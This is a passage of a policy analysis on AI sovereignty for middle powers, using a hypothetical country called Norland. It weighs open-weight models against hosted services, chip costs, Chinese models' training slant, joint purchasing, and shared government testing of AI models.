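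The critics are largely right about how much dependence remains, but they pay too little attention to how quickly a supplier can exploit it. A developer or cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, but a ban on new chips works slowly because the installed ones keep running. A state that buys chips and runs them itself therefore gains several years to negotiate or find another supplier. It gains much less time if an American cloud company operates the new data centre.

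### Models that nobody can switch off or recall

Open-weight models offer the best protection against a sudden loss of access. Once Norland has stored the weights of Kimi K3, neither Moonshot nor any government can withdraw them from abroad. Norland also needs chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 to serve users, although 35 would be enough to hold the weights. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the cost of a large cluster, one 64-chip installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and twenty would cost roughly $40 million to $60 million.

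The same property limits what a regulator can do when something goes wrong. If testers find that Kimi K3 gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, Moonshot can publish a safer version and Norland can order its hospitals and cloud companies to delete the old one, but other people will keep their copies.

Relying on open weights makes a government less vulnerable to a foreign state but less able to protect the public from the model. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for office work or translation. It becomes much worse as open models get closer to being able to help with serious attacks, and by then a country's own restraint makes little difference because foreign developers decide what to publish.

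Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that sovereign AI is currently likely to run on Chinese code. Singapore's programme for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, is one example. It began in 2023 with about $52 million and trained its first models from scratch on Amazon's cloud. Later versions adapted open models from Meta and Google, and in 2025 the programme also adopted Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

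Running a Chinese model on domestic servers prevents its developer from seeing what users type, but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Chavez describes a Taiwanese research model that, when asked for the date of National Day, gave 1 October, China's national day. The developers blamed the model's tendency to invent facts, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such errors worse. A government can catch mistakes like this by testing, but a subtler slant or a deliberately planted weakness is much harder to find.

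Access to new open models is not guaranteed either. China could tell its developers to stop publishing them, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, among others, publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against them in Washington the same week. All of these companies had money at stake. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store the weights themselves, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service.

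### What middle powers can do together

Joint purchasing already exists for supercomputers. The EU and more than 30 countries buy and run them through EuroHPC, a public body in Luxembourg. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a supercomputer set up in India in 2026 with Emirati money and American chips. The EU's proposed cloud bill would add joint purchasing of cloud services, and the gigafactories are still at the bidding stage.

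Countries that share resources would save less on emergency computing capacity than on expertise. Suppose Norland and four neighbours each needed 1,280 chips to keep public services running without American models. A US order would probably cut off all five at once, so a shared centre would need all 6,400 chips. But one evaluation team costing $40 million a year could test a model for all five countries, while five separate teams would cost $200 million a year.

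The AI Act is the main working example of common rules. A country outside the EU can copy its requirements, which adds little work for developers that already comply. A wider group, including Britain, Canada and Japan, has signed the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, but the treaty sets general principles and gives no regulator the power to inspect a model. The access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski want middle powers to seek together are still a proposal. Australia or Norland would have a better chance of getting them as part of a group with the Netherlands and Japan, because the United States needs those two countries' help with chip controls.

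Shared testing has progressed further. An international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, has run joint tests, including some of AI agents. Its members include the United States, Britain, Australia, France and the EU. The institutes can compare methods and publish results, but each must still get its own access to unreleased models.

AISI could go further by asking developers to let it test models on its partners' behalf and share the findings with those partners before release. OpenAI would then face one set of tests instead of several, and Australia would learn of a dangerous model before its citizens could use it. No such arrangement appears to exist, and OpenAI would have to agree to it.
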